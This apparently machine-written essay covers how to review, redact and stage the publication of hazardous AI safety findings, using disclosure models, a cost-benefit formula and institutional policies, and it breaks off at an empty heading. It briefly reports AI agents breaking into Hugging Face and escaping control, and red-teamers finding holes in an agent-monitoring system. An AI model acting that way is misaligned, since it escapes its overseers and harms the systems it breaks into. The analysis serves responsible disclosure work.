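# Pre-publication review and staged disclosure of hazardous AI safety findings

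## Hazardous safety findings and the choices about publishing them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. A hazardous safety finding is a true result of this research that could help someone cause harm if it spread. For example, a company's testers may learn that a new model gives real help with building a weapon, or a graduate student may find a way past the safeguards of a chatbot that millions of people use.

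Hazardous safety findings pose a type of information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that someone may use to cause harm. Most of these findings are also dual-use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers, so people disagree about whether to publish them. A finding that helped only attackers would be easy to withhold. For dual-use findings, researchers and their institutions need some form of pre-publication review to decide whether and in what form to publish.

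### Why safety work produces them

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the usual way of managing the risks of an AI system. Assessors measure what the system can do, and the developer has to act if the result crosses a risk threshold. The paper's example of crossing a threshold is a system that could substantially assist malicious users with cyberattacks.

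A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do or assist with seriously harmful tasks. It is of little use unless the testers try hard at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out the model's full ability. An evaluator who asks once, gets a refusal and concludes that the model is safe has learned almost nothing about what a determined user could extract. Competent evaluators therefore do much of what an attacker would do, and they end up with a record of it. They most want to know the uplift, which is how much a model (or a piece of information) raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with what that person could do without it.

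*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes ordinary AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show that certain behaviour will not appear even when people try to elicit it. The evidence for safety comes from attempts to break the system, and the rare failures are more informative than a high average score. Developers need the list of failures to repair the model, but attackers could also use it.

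Questions that test AI models for dangerous knowledge can themselves be sensitive. TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* describes a 2024 project in which the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety paid experts $200,000 to produce 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Much of the work went into finding questions that would detect dangerous knowledge and still be safe to publish. That caution made the scores somewhat less meaningful, since a high score does not show that a model would help someone carry out an attack. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, although other research at the time suggested that it helped a would-be bioterrorist no more than the internet did.

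Researchers sometimes build the hazard themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss Grover, a model that a University of Washington team designed to generate fake news because they thought defenders should study what a malicious actor would make. The team published the code and dataset with the research, gave the larger model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to researchers who requested them by email, and released the weights publicly several months later. Purely defensive work carries some of the same risk, since attackers can learn how to avoid detection from a detector's design.

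### Three kinds of finding

How to handle a finding depends largely on who, if anyone, can do something about it.

A capability result shows that a model can assist with harm. There may be no bug to fix, because the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help a poisoner. A developer can add filters or hold the model back, but other developers may reach the same capability later. Partnership on AI, which brings companies, academics and civil-society groups together on AI practice, gives realistic fake video as an example of this difficulty. Such video exploits the limits of human eyesight, so no company can issue a fix, and it is unclear whom to notify. Researchers who work on detection are one option, but anyone can claim to be one.

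A flaw in a deployed model is a defect in a system that people already use, such as a reliable way around its safeguards. The finder can report it to the affected developer, meaning the company or group whose model has the reported flaw or capability. The developer can often repair the model on its own servers before the flaw becomes public. If it has let people download the weights, however, it cannot repair their copies, and the flaw becomes about as permanent as a capability result. The finder may well have tested the model without permission, which explains the interest in a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules.

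If a state treats a finding as a security matter, the decision to publish may not belong to the author. Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret, with penalties for releasing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American precedents: the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear-weapon design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications with national security implications. Neither law was written for AI evaluations, but a test of whether a model can help with weapon design could easily produce a transcript that touches on nuclear-weapon design.

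A single finding can belong to all three kinds. If a trick defeats the safeguards of a public chatbot and the chatbot then gives sound advice on a nuclear device, the finder has a bug report, a capability result and possibly a legal problem. Telling the developer deals with the bug but doesn't settle whether to publish the capability result or resolve any legal problem.

### Four parts that authors can release separately

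A hazardous finding has at least four parts, and an author can publish any of them while withholding the others.

| Part | What it is | In a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | That the capability or flaw exists | "This model can help a novice attack a network" |
| The measured result | How strong or how frequent the effect is | Success rates with and without the model |
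| The method | How the researchers produced it | The elicitation, step by step |
| The artefacts | The materials they used or made | Test tasks, transcripts, code, modified weights |

Shevlane and Dafoe divide what can be published more finely, from basic insights through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. They observe that a publication without code or tools is harder for low-skilled attackers to apply, but also harder for low-skilled defenders. Each part can also be released in more or less hazardous forms. Partnership on AI gives the example of code that trains a model on a single processor, which has far less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds of processors.

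Redaction means removing parts of a document and publishing the rest. It makes sense when the public benefits mostly from knowing the fact and the measured result, while most of the danger comes from the method and the artefacts. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but keep the synthesis route secret. Authors can also use staged disclosure, releasing a finding over time in parts or to progressively wider audiences.

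Publishing part of a finding can reveal the rest. Partnership on AI warns that in some cases even announcing a new capability could be dangerous, presumably because others then learn that the search is worth the effort. It also imagines an organisation that publishes only the portions it judges harmless, and a student who works out the rest from them and posts it. Independent rediscovery, when someone else finds the same thing without access to the original work, can also end a secret at any time.

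### Three approaches to disclosure, and what publication is for

Full disclosure means publishing everything at once. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a 2003 case in which a researcher published details of a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. The researcher said there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of replacing the system. Building owners therefore learned of a problem that was expensive to fix, and burglars could learn of it the same day.

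Coordinated disclosure means first telling the party that can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed date. For example, someone who finds a security flaw in Microsoft's software tells Microsoft, waits for the patch and then publishes. The embargo is the agreed period in which some parties know of the finding but nobody publishes it.

Non-disclosure means the finding stays with the people who made it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise under a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute completed a report on the exercise but never released it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Unnamed sources attributed this to fear of a clash with the incoming administration. The institute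 declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed, but if the sources are right, the decision had little to do with hazard.

Which approach fits depends on what publication would be for. The usual purposes are warning, fixing, replication and accountability, and different people want them.

Users, defenders and policymakers want a warning, so they mostly need to know that the hazard exists and roughly how large it is. The affected developer has to fix the problem, so it needs the method in working detail, early and in private. Other developers with similar models have nearly as strong a claim to that detail, but researchers can easily overlook them when they arrange disclosure with only the affected developer.

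Replication matters to other researchers and to anyone who must rely on the claim. Redaction damages it more than any other purpose of publication, because checking a result requires the method and often the artefacts. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and had a single coder (the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%), but it is enough to suggest that outside checking is not routine. For sensitive work, he proposes controlled access, in which vetted replicators, but not the public, receive the material under agreed terms.

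Legislators, journalists, the public and sometimes a company's own staff want accountability, usually more than the company itself does. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, independent researchers found further incidents of agents escaping control that, they say, OpenAI knew about and kept quiet, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), a report from the broadcaster NPR. Holding a company to account for such incidents requires knowing what happened, when and on what scale, but seldom requires knowing the technique. A company that cites hazard as its reason for withholding even the fact that an incident occurred therefore needs a strong justification.

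Researchers also want credit for their work. Partnership on AI suggests that those who delay a paper could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the paper's contents but can later prove the paper existed when the hash was published.

### Where the norms came from, 2018 to 2021

Machine-learning researchers in the 2010s published nearly everything, often with code. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) questioned that habit in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a workshop at Oxford the year before. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. They asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. As options to investigate, they proposed risk assessment before publication, selective sharing among trusted organisations and a confidential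 channel for reporting flaws in AI systems, though they asked whether pre-publication assessment would be premature. They also warned that concern about misuse could become an excuse for secrecy actually motivated by corporate competitiveness, and suggested that anyone who restricts publication should state the reasons in public.

The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) noted that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, includes one principle in favour of restricting access when misuse is likely to endanger the public and another in favour of keeping AI research open to all. They traced much of the disagreement to questions that evidence could in principle help answer: how bad misuse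 would be compared with the concentration of power that secrecy encourages, whether holding back works if a rival will publish anyway, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon enough to justify building procedures early. On the last question, later developments have supported those who favoured caution.

They also pointed out that full openness had never been the default in practice, since few laboratories always published systems that others could run. Google had already said in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it.

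Many arguments for openness came from computer security, where publishing a flaw tends to get it patched. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such language models were not dangerous. When his own team later published one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted the argument for publishing software flaws but concluded that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI, because a software patch is often quick to write and easy to distribute, while many misuses of AI have no patch.

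Partnership on AI then tried to turn the debate into shared practice with a 2021 white paper that made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The paper focused mainly on coordination problems. One laboratory may delay a release to prepare defences while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any, or a conference may reject a careful paper because its rules require all the data. The white paper also listed the risk that a company could use responsible publication as cover for protecting its intellectual property, much as Brundage and colleagues had feared.

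### What is different in 2026

The 2019 debate was mostly about authors deciding whether to publish what they had built. In 2026, a few companies keep the strongest models in-house. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying an Axios report with more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models as far more capable than the public ones. Outside researchers cannot study those models, or find anything about them worth disclosing, unless the company gives them access.

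A few outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two visits. In March an employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with access similar to employees'.

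The terms of such a visit determine what the public learns from it. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but could not redact a conclusion because it is unfavourable. The evaluator should also indicate, in a published redaction summary statement, whether the redacted material mattered to its conclusions.

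Governments now also claim a role in these decisions. The US testing centre for AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised its framework for those tests by the beginning of August but had not made it public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part.

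## Weighing what publication would help and harm

On security grounds alone, a hazardous finding is worth publishing if it helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause. Shevlane and Dafoe worked out what that balance depends on, deliberately leaving out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. A finding that fails their test could therefore still be worth publishing for other reasons.

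### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication does not help attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by getting it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Other attackers still need to notice the paper, understand it and put it to use, which may take money, equipment and skills that the paper does not supply. The people who gain most are therefore moderately skilled, able to apply the finding but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It widens to include people with little skill if the release contains working code they can run, and to include experts if it contains an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had.

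Defenders may also already know about the weakness. A technology company with a large research staff may have found it independently, and a warning about the one obvious way to misuse a technology is redundant. A warning about one hidden flaw among many is much more useful. Defenders also need a remedy, so publication has to lead people to work on one, an effective remedy has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who is exposed. A company can change a website's code for all its users at once, but millions of people would each have to decide to stop trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

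### Software, biology and AI

Nearly every factor favors publishing software flaws. A patch is quick to write and distribute, and it usually removes the flaw completely. New flaws appear constantly and are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find a given one on their own. Publication does relatively little harm once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

Research on how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders less. It may speed up a treatment if scientists can develop one in reasonable time, but some viruses are hard to counter, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe's most extreme case is uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

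*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* tentatively predicts that publishing AI research will do net security harm in "a significant fraction of cases", mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to give up. Detection is of limited help. When the team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, filtered out the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Screening telephone calls for cloned voices might require surveillance of the calls.

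That argument concerned AI research in general, and safety findings vary more. A way around a chatbot's safeguards is close to the software case if the model runs only on its developer's servers, though blocking one version of a trick often leaves similar versions working. Evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen is mostly like the biology case. The developer can delay misuse by restricting the model, but lasting protection depends on defences against the pathogen itself.

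### A formula for comparing releases

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

value = D − (1 − r)A

D is the harm that defenders prevent because of the release. A is the harm that attackers cause using the release, and r is the share of A that independent rediscovery would have caused anyway. A(1 − r) is therefore the harm that publication adds.

Suppose researchers can publish a full paper or a redacted version without the method. Using invented numbers, suppose full release has D = 10 and A = 6, while redacted release has D = 8 and A = 1.

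| r | Value of full release | Value of redacted release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 7.8 |

Redaction gives up 2 units of defence to avoid up to 5 units of attack. If attackers would cause a fraction r of those 5 units even without publication, redaction avoids only 5(1 − r) units, so it is worthwhile only when r is below 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

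The estimate of r depends heavily on which attackers the author considers. Suppose capable groups account for 2 of the 6 units of A and would cause 90% of that harm unaided, while less skilled people account for the other 4 and would cause only 10% of theirs. Then r is (1.8 + 0.4)/6, or about 0.37, and redaction is clearly the better choice if the same r applies to both versions. An author who considers only foreign intelligence services might assume an r of 0.9 and release everything. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against focusing on the most capable attackers in this way.

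Shevlane and Dafoe would also forbid authors to raise r on the grounds that another research group will soon publish the same finding. If every group reasons like that, every group publishes, so they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule against guesses about rivals. But they also exclude the argument that existing literature already contains most of the finding, which seems to go too far. If the same method is already online, withholding it hinders defenders somewhat and protects almost nobody.

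The formula also makes it easy to forget that defenders can rediscover findings too. If defenders would have averted the same share r of the harm without the paper, D needs the same discount as A, and the value becomes (1 − r)(D − A). In the example, redaction is then better than full release at every r below 1, because 8 − 1 is more than 10 − 6. "Attackers will find it anyway" is therefore a good argument for full release only if attackers are considerably more likely than defenders to find it.

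### How little anyone knows about r

The best data come from software security, and the estimates differ widely. A 2017 study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated that others had discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret software flaws after one year and 40% after 14 years (reported by CyberScoop). In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 12.57% of flaws in the Chrome browser had a second discoverer within 60 days. The cyber-policy researcher Jason Healey objected to RAND's figure (reported by The Intercept, 2017). He thought RAND should have compared its stockpile with those of other exploit sellers, because people who report bugs for rewards tend to look for different flaws from people who build attacks, but outsiders can rarely see those stockpiles.

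AI tools have probably raised the rate. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. He also noted that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack. So A may be rising along with r, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

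Duplicate reports are an indirect measure of r, because they mostly count rediscovery by people who tell the vendor, whereas r concerns harm by people who don't. There is also little reason to expect software rates to hold for AI findings. An author may only be able to say that r is probably high for a trick that takes one line of text, and lower for an elicitation method that took specialists months to develop.

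### When several groups hold the same finding

Several laboratories often reach similar results, and each decides alone whether to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to harmful releases even when everyone means well. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, much as an auction's winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose ten laboratories hold a finding whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88%.

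The calculation assumes that the groups err independently. AI safety groups read the same papers and hire from one another, so their errors are probably correlated, which would lower the 65% towards 10%. The probability would still be higher than any single group's chance of error.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Groups can share their reasoning before anyone acts, although describing a hazardous finding to other groups may itself be the disclosure in dispute. They can also hold a majority vote or defer to an institution with authority over the decision. A group that cannot talk to the others can require a higher estimate of the value of publishing before it goes ahead. In one version of their model, a group that is the only one deciding should publish if its estimate is above zero, but with four groups, each should publish only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation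 above zero.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that borrows from the theory of jury voting, points out that the unilateralist's curse occurs in full only when groups naively follow their own impressions. A more reflective group would notice that its choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and that everyone else's silence is evidence against publishing. But reflective groups also withhold some beneficial findings. With fifteen groups whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and a finding as likely to be beneficial as harmful, a harmful finding is published about 99% of the time if each group follows its own impression. If they all reason strategically, solving the post's model lowers that to about 43%, but a beneficial finding stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 2% of the time, which is a strong argument for groups to consult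 one another.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist who advances a promising molecule with possible side effects does little harm, because later stages of drug development are designed to catch them. He expects the curse to matter where society lacks such safeguards, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. Publishing a dangerous method fits his exception well, since no one can stop it at a later stage.

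Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is a more awkward case. The officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the vote could include the people affected by the decision. The second reply matters for AI companies. If an employee knows that the company has hidden an incident, colleagues with the same access are poorly placed to judge whether the public should hear of it.

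Letting the most cautious group decide creates the opposite problem. If any of ten groups can block a beneficial release, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Something similar happened to a report by Microsoft and the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, which found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some systems for screening DNA orders. James Diggans of Twist said at a workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), that reviewers' opinions followed their own tolerance for risk. He said the least tolerant can have outsized influence because material keeps being removed until every reviewer is satisfied.

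Another speaker, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, reported that his firm's outside reviewers agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the firm had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. As a precaution, the company left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for one of its models, which made the model worse at some tasks that vaccine researchers care about. In the formula, that loss reduces D, and it affects people who are not represented in the review.

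### RAND's framework for scoring a disclosure

RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has developed a set of forms for weighing the benefits and harms of publication. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) provides 26 questions, a scoring scale and a spreadsheet toolkit. The paper is a working draft that has not been peer reviewed. It covers biosecurity research, including work on AI in biology, but not AI flaws in general. Its definition of a serious hazard matches one in a US policy on dual-use research. An executive order rescinded that policy in May 2025, according to the National Academies.

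Researchers answer the first 10 questions when they propose a project, typically in under half an hour. They first consider whether the work is likely to uncover a new type of information hazard, add an instance of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. If the answer is yes or maybe, they describe the information, the harm it could cause, who could misuse it and how they would reduce the risk. They also list the information's benefits, including those unrelated to security. They answer the other 16 questions within eight weeks of starting the project, when they know more, which takes about an hour. At the end of the project, they go through both sets again before publishing.

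The answers to eight of the later questions determine the scores. The researchers rate likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), on a scale adapted from a US intelligence standard, and consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set of ratings, convert the averages into what the framework calls anchored scores, and look up the pair in a five-by-five matrix to place the work in one of four risk groups.

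| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous content such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

In the paper's example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so its authors would publish the results without the method. This is only a recommendation, and the organisation's leadership decides after reading the written answers. Leadership can call in a review board for hard cases.

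Both axes of the matrix measure risk, so the scores are a rough estimate of the formula's A, while D appears only in the written answers. Two findings with identical scores may deserve different treatment if only one of them lets defenders fix a vulnerability, and a user who relies on the matrix alone will miss this. The recommendation for the critical group also works better for proposed research than for existing results. A tester who has already produced a dangerous transcript cannot undo that, and will have to treat it at least as strictly as a high-risk one.

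### The objection that the scores are falsely precise

Rating risks from 1 to 5 can make a guess look like a measurement, as Atanda and colleagues largely concede. Their scale can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same band, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. This matters most for unlikely catastrophes, for which they recommend estimating the expected harm directly. Averaging is also a problem because ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same average as four 3s. Diggans raised the more basic problem at the workshop that expert ratings are opinions, which nobody can check by making the proteins and testing whether they work as weapons.

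The formula's result is just as sensitive to the estimate of A. If A for full release in the invented example is 12 instead of 6, the two releases break even at about r = 0.82. If it is 3, full release is better at any r above zero. An author who knows A only to within a factor of two needs a good estimate of r to say much about which release is better, and such estimates are rare.

Still, the uncertainty remains even if nobody estimates r, and authors who publish in full without mentioning it are acting as if it were high enough. Rough numbers at least help reviewers see which of their disagreements affect the decision. In the original example, reviewers who put r at 0.7 and 0.9 can stop arguing, because both should favour full release. Reviewers who put it at 0.5 and 0.7 need to find out more.

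Small differences in the totals deserve no weight. At r = 0.5, redaction leads by 7.5 to 7.0, a gap far smaller than the error in any of the inputs. When the result is that close, it makes sense to publish the redacted version first, because the authors can add the method later but cannot withdraw it once it is public.

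## Who reviews a finding, by what criteria and with what record

Pre-publication review brings other people into the decision to publish, because an author who has spent months on a finding is badly placed to judge alone whether publishing it would help defenders more than attackers. An organisation setting up a review process has to decide what starts a review, who takes part, what they record, who can overrule them and when they revisit the decision.

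### Journals, conferences and preprints

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 59% agreed (20% strongly, 39% somewhat) that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. In the question, this meant a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than giving a committee power to withhold a paper. Respondents also thought that authors should almost always share detailed descriptions of their methods, which redaction usually removes. Only 17% of those invited took part, and their answers are now seven years old, so the survey is evidence about the norms of 2019 and not about opinion today.

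Conferences and journals also do some review themselves. In 2020, NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics reviewers. The publisher Springer, in its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, reserves the right to require a separate peer review of a manuscript's dual-use risk and to decline or retract the paper. Springer expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". The policy lists biological, nuclear and chemical threats but is not limited to them, so an editor would have to work out how it applies to a paper on a chatbot's safeguards.

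A journal achieves little by refusing a paper that is already online as a preprint. Poste and Gillum (2023) describe a team at an American university that showed how to hack the negative-pressure systems that keep pathogens inside laboratories. The team posted the attack in great detail, along with countermeasures, before any editor could suggest disclosing it privately instead. Poste and Gillum point out that the researchers could have gone to the manufacturers, the government agencies that oversee laboratory security and the professional association for biosafety.

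Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material appears on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used a keyword filter to pick out 2,361. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria. If the remaining keyword matches are similar, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged.

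That figure is rough, because the researchers did not check the scores against human judgement on a large scale, and a second model scored the same papers 0.19 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored them 1.16. A flagged abstract also falls far short of a usable method, which would normally be in the full text. Still, the study suggests that a cheap first screen is feasible. Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors declare sensitive content with a checkbox, and that institutional biosafety committees use automated screening to decide which papers an expert should read.

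AI researchers routinely post preprints, and an evaluation group can publish on its own website. Their employer is therefore often the last party that can change a release before it goes out.

### What starts a review

An important part of a review policy is its default, which applies when nobody makes a decision about a finding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, decided to keep most of its results internal. Nate Soares, then its head, announced the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

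Soares mainly worried that nobody could predict where a theoretical insight would lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, in which case MIRI should share it widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which turned out to be central to machine learning. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they could decide about publication later. Soares expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks, including fewer collaborators, less outside feedback, and more difficulty recruiting and fundraising. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step useful if only because others could learn from its consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

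According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". The organisation has since turned towards policy and outreach. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, or the problems may have been too hard, but outsiders cannot tell because they cannot read the unpublished work.

Conjecture, an AI alignment start-up, wrote a more detailed policy four years later. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) labels every new project secret, private or public at the outset. Only specific named people may know about a secret project, and only members of listed groups may know about a private one. Anyone may know about a public one. Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and the company agrees by default. Under the policy, a new technical project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret.

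The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, such as a faster way to train networks. It would usually not cover a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards or evidence that a model helps with weapons work. An organisation that copied the policy for hazardous safety findings would need to widen its scope first.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards. Volunteers from a company's safety teams would read each paper's abstract, skim the relevant parts and exempt harmless papers. Wasil and colleagues expected a board to choose only three to ten decisions for full review at the publishing rate of the time. They also encourage researchers to approach the board while planning a project, particularly before a large training run.

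Navaie's code of research norms starts from the opposite default. Authors publish, and a committee meets when they want to withhold something. This is a good check on unnecessary secrecy, but the committee would never review a hazard that an author failed to notice. An organisation that adopts this procedure therefore also needs something like the abstract screening that Wasil and colleagues propose.

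| | Default | Who must agree to a change | When they look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Keep results internal | Not specified | No fixed time |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Secret, if the work might advance capabilities | Everyone on the project and, before publication, a strong majority of outside advisers | When someone proposes a change |
| Wasil and colleagues (proposal) | Review major releases | The company's leadership, or the board if its decisions are binding | After a set time, or when another team publishes |
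| Navaie (proposal) | Publish | A review committee, to restrict | On a stated date or condition, or on appeal |

The policy METR described in February 2026 has a different purpose. METR evaluates unreleased models, so many of the secrets it holds belong to other organisations. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR eventually publishes much of its own work on methods. The levels specify who may hear about a finding today, but an evaluator that makes a hazardous finding also needs a way to decide whether the public should ever hear about it.

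### Who decides, and who can overrule them

Wasil and colleagues propose that each board include at least one member from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams, with the option of consulting outsiders. The board would have a fixed period, such as two weeks, to recommend full publication, partial publication or no publication. Each company would decide whether the recommendation was binding. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a member who knows the leadership is excited about a paper may fear retaliation for recommending against publishing it. The problem is worse if the board is only advisory, because its members then risk retaliation without being able to stop the release.

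Some companies already had committees that could review hazardous findings. Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to a 2022 account that Wasil and colleagues cite. The criteria a committee applies and how often the leadership overrules it are much more informative than how often it meets.

At Conjecture, the chief executive is also the "infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project. He makes the final decision on adding someone to a secret project, but he can make one public only if every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers as the trusted outsiders, including Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

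Requiring unanimity protects against a careless release, but it also lets any one member block a beneficial one, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a beneficial release, a team of five will agree 77% of the time and a team of 30 will agree 21% of the time. Conjecture used the same arithmetic to explain why it limits access to its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping them, the chance that all 30 do is 21%.

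Navaie's committee has at least three members: the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims that will justify deploying a model or setting policy, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on human subjects.

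The principal investigator knows the work best but also has an interest in the outcome. This conflict of interest is probably tolerable if the investigator has only one of three votes, but it would be safer if the investigator answered questions and left the vote to the others.

Anyone may challenge a restriction through a public channel on the grounds that it is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction is past its review date. A new committee decides the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. The challenger has to argue without seeing the withheld material, so the quality of an appeal depends on how much the public record contains.

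### What the reviewers write down

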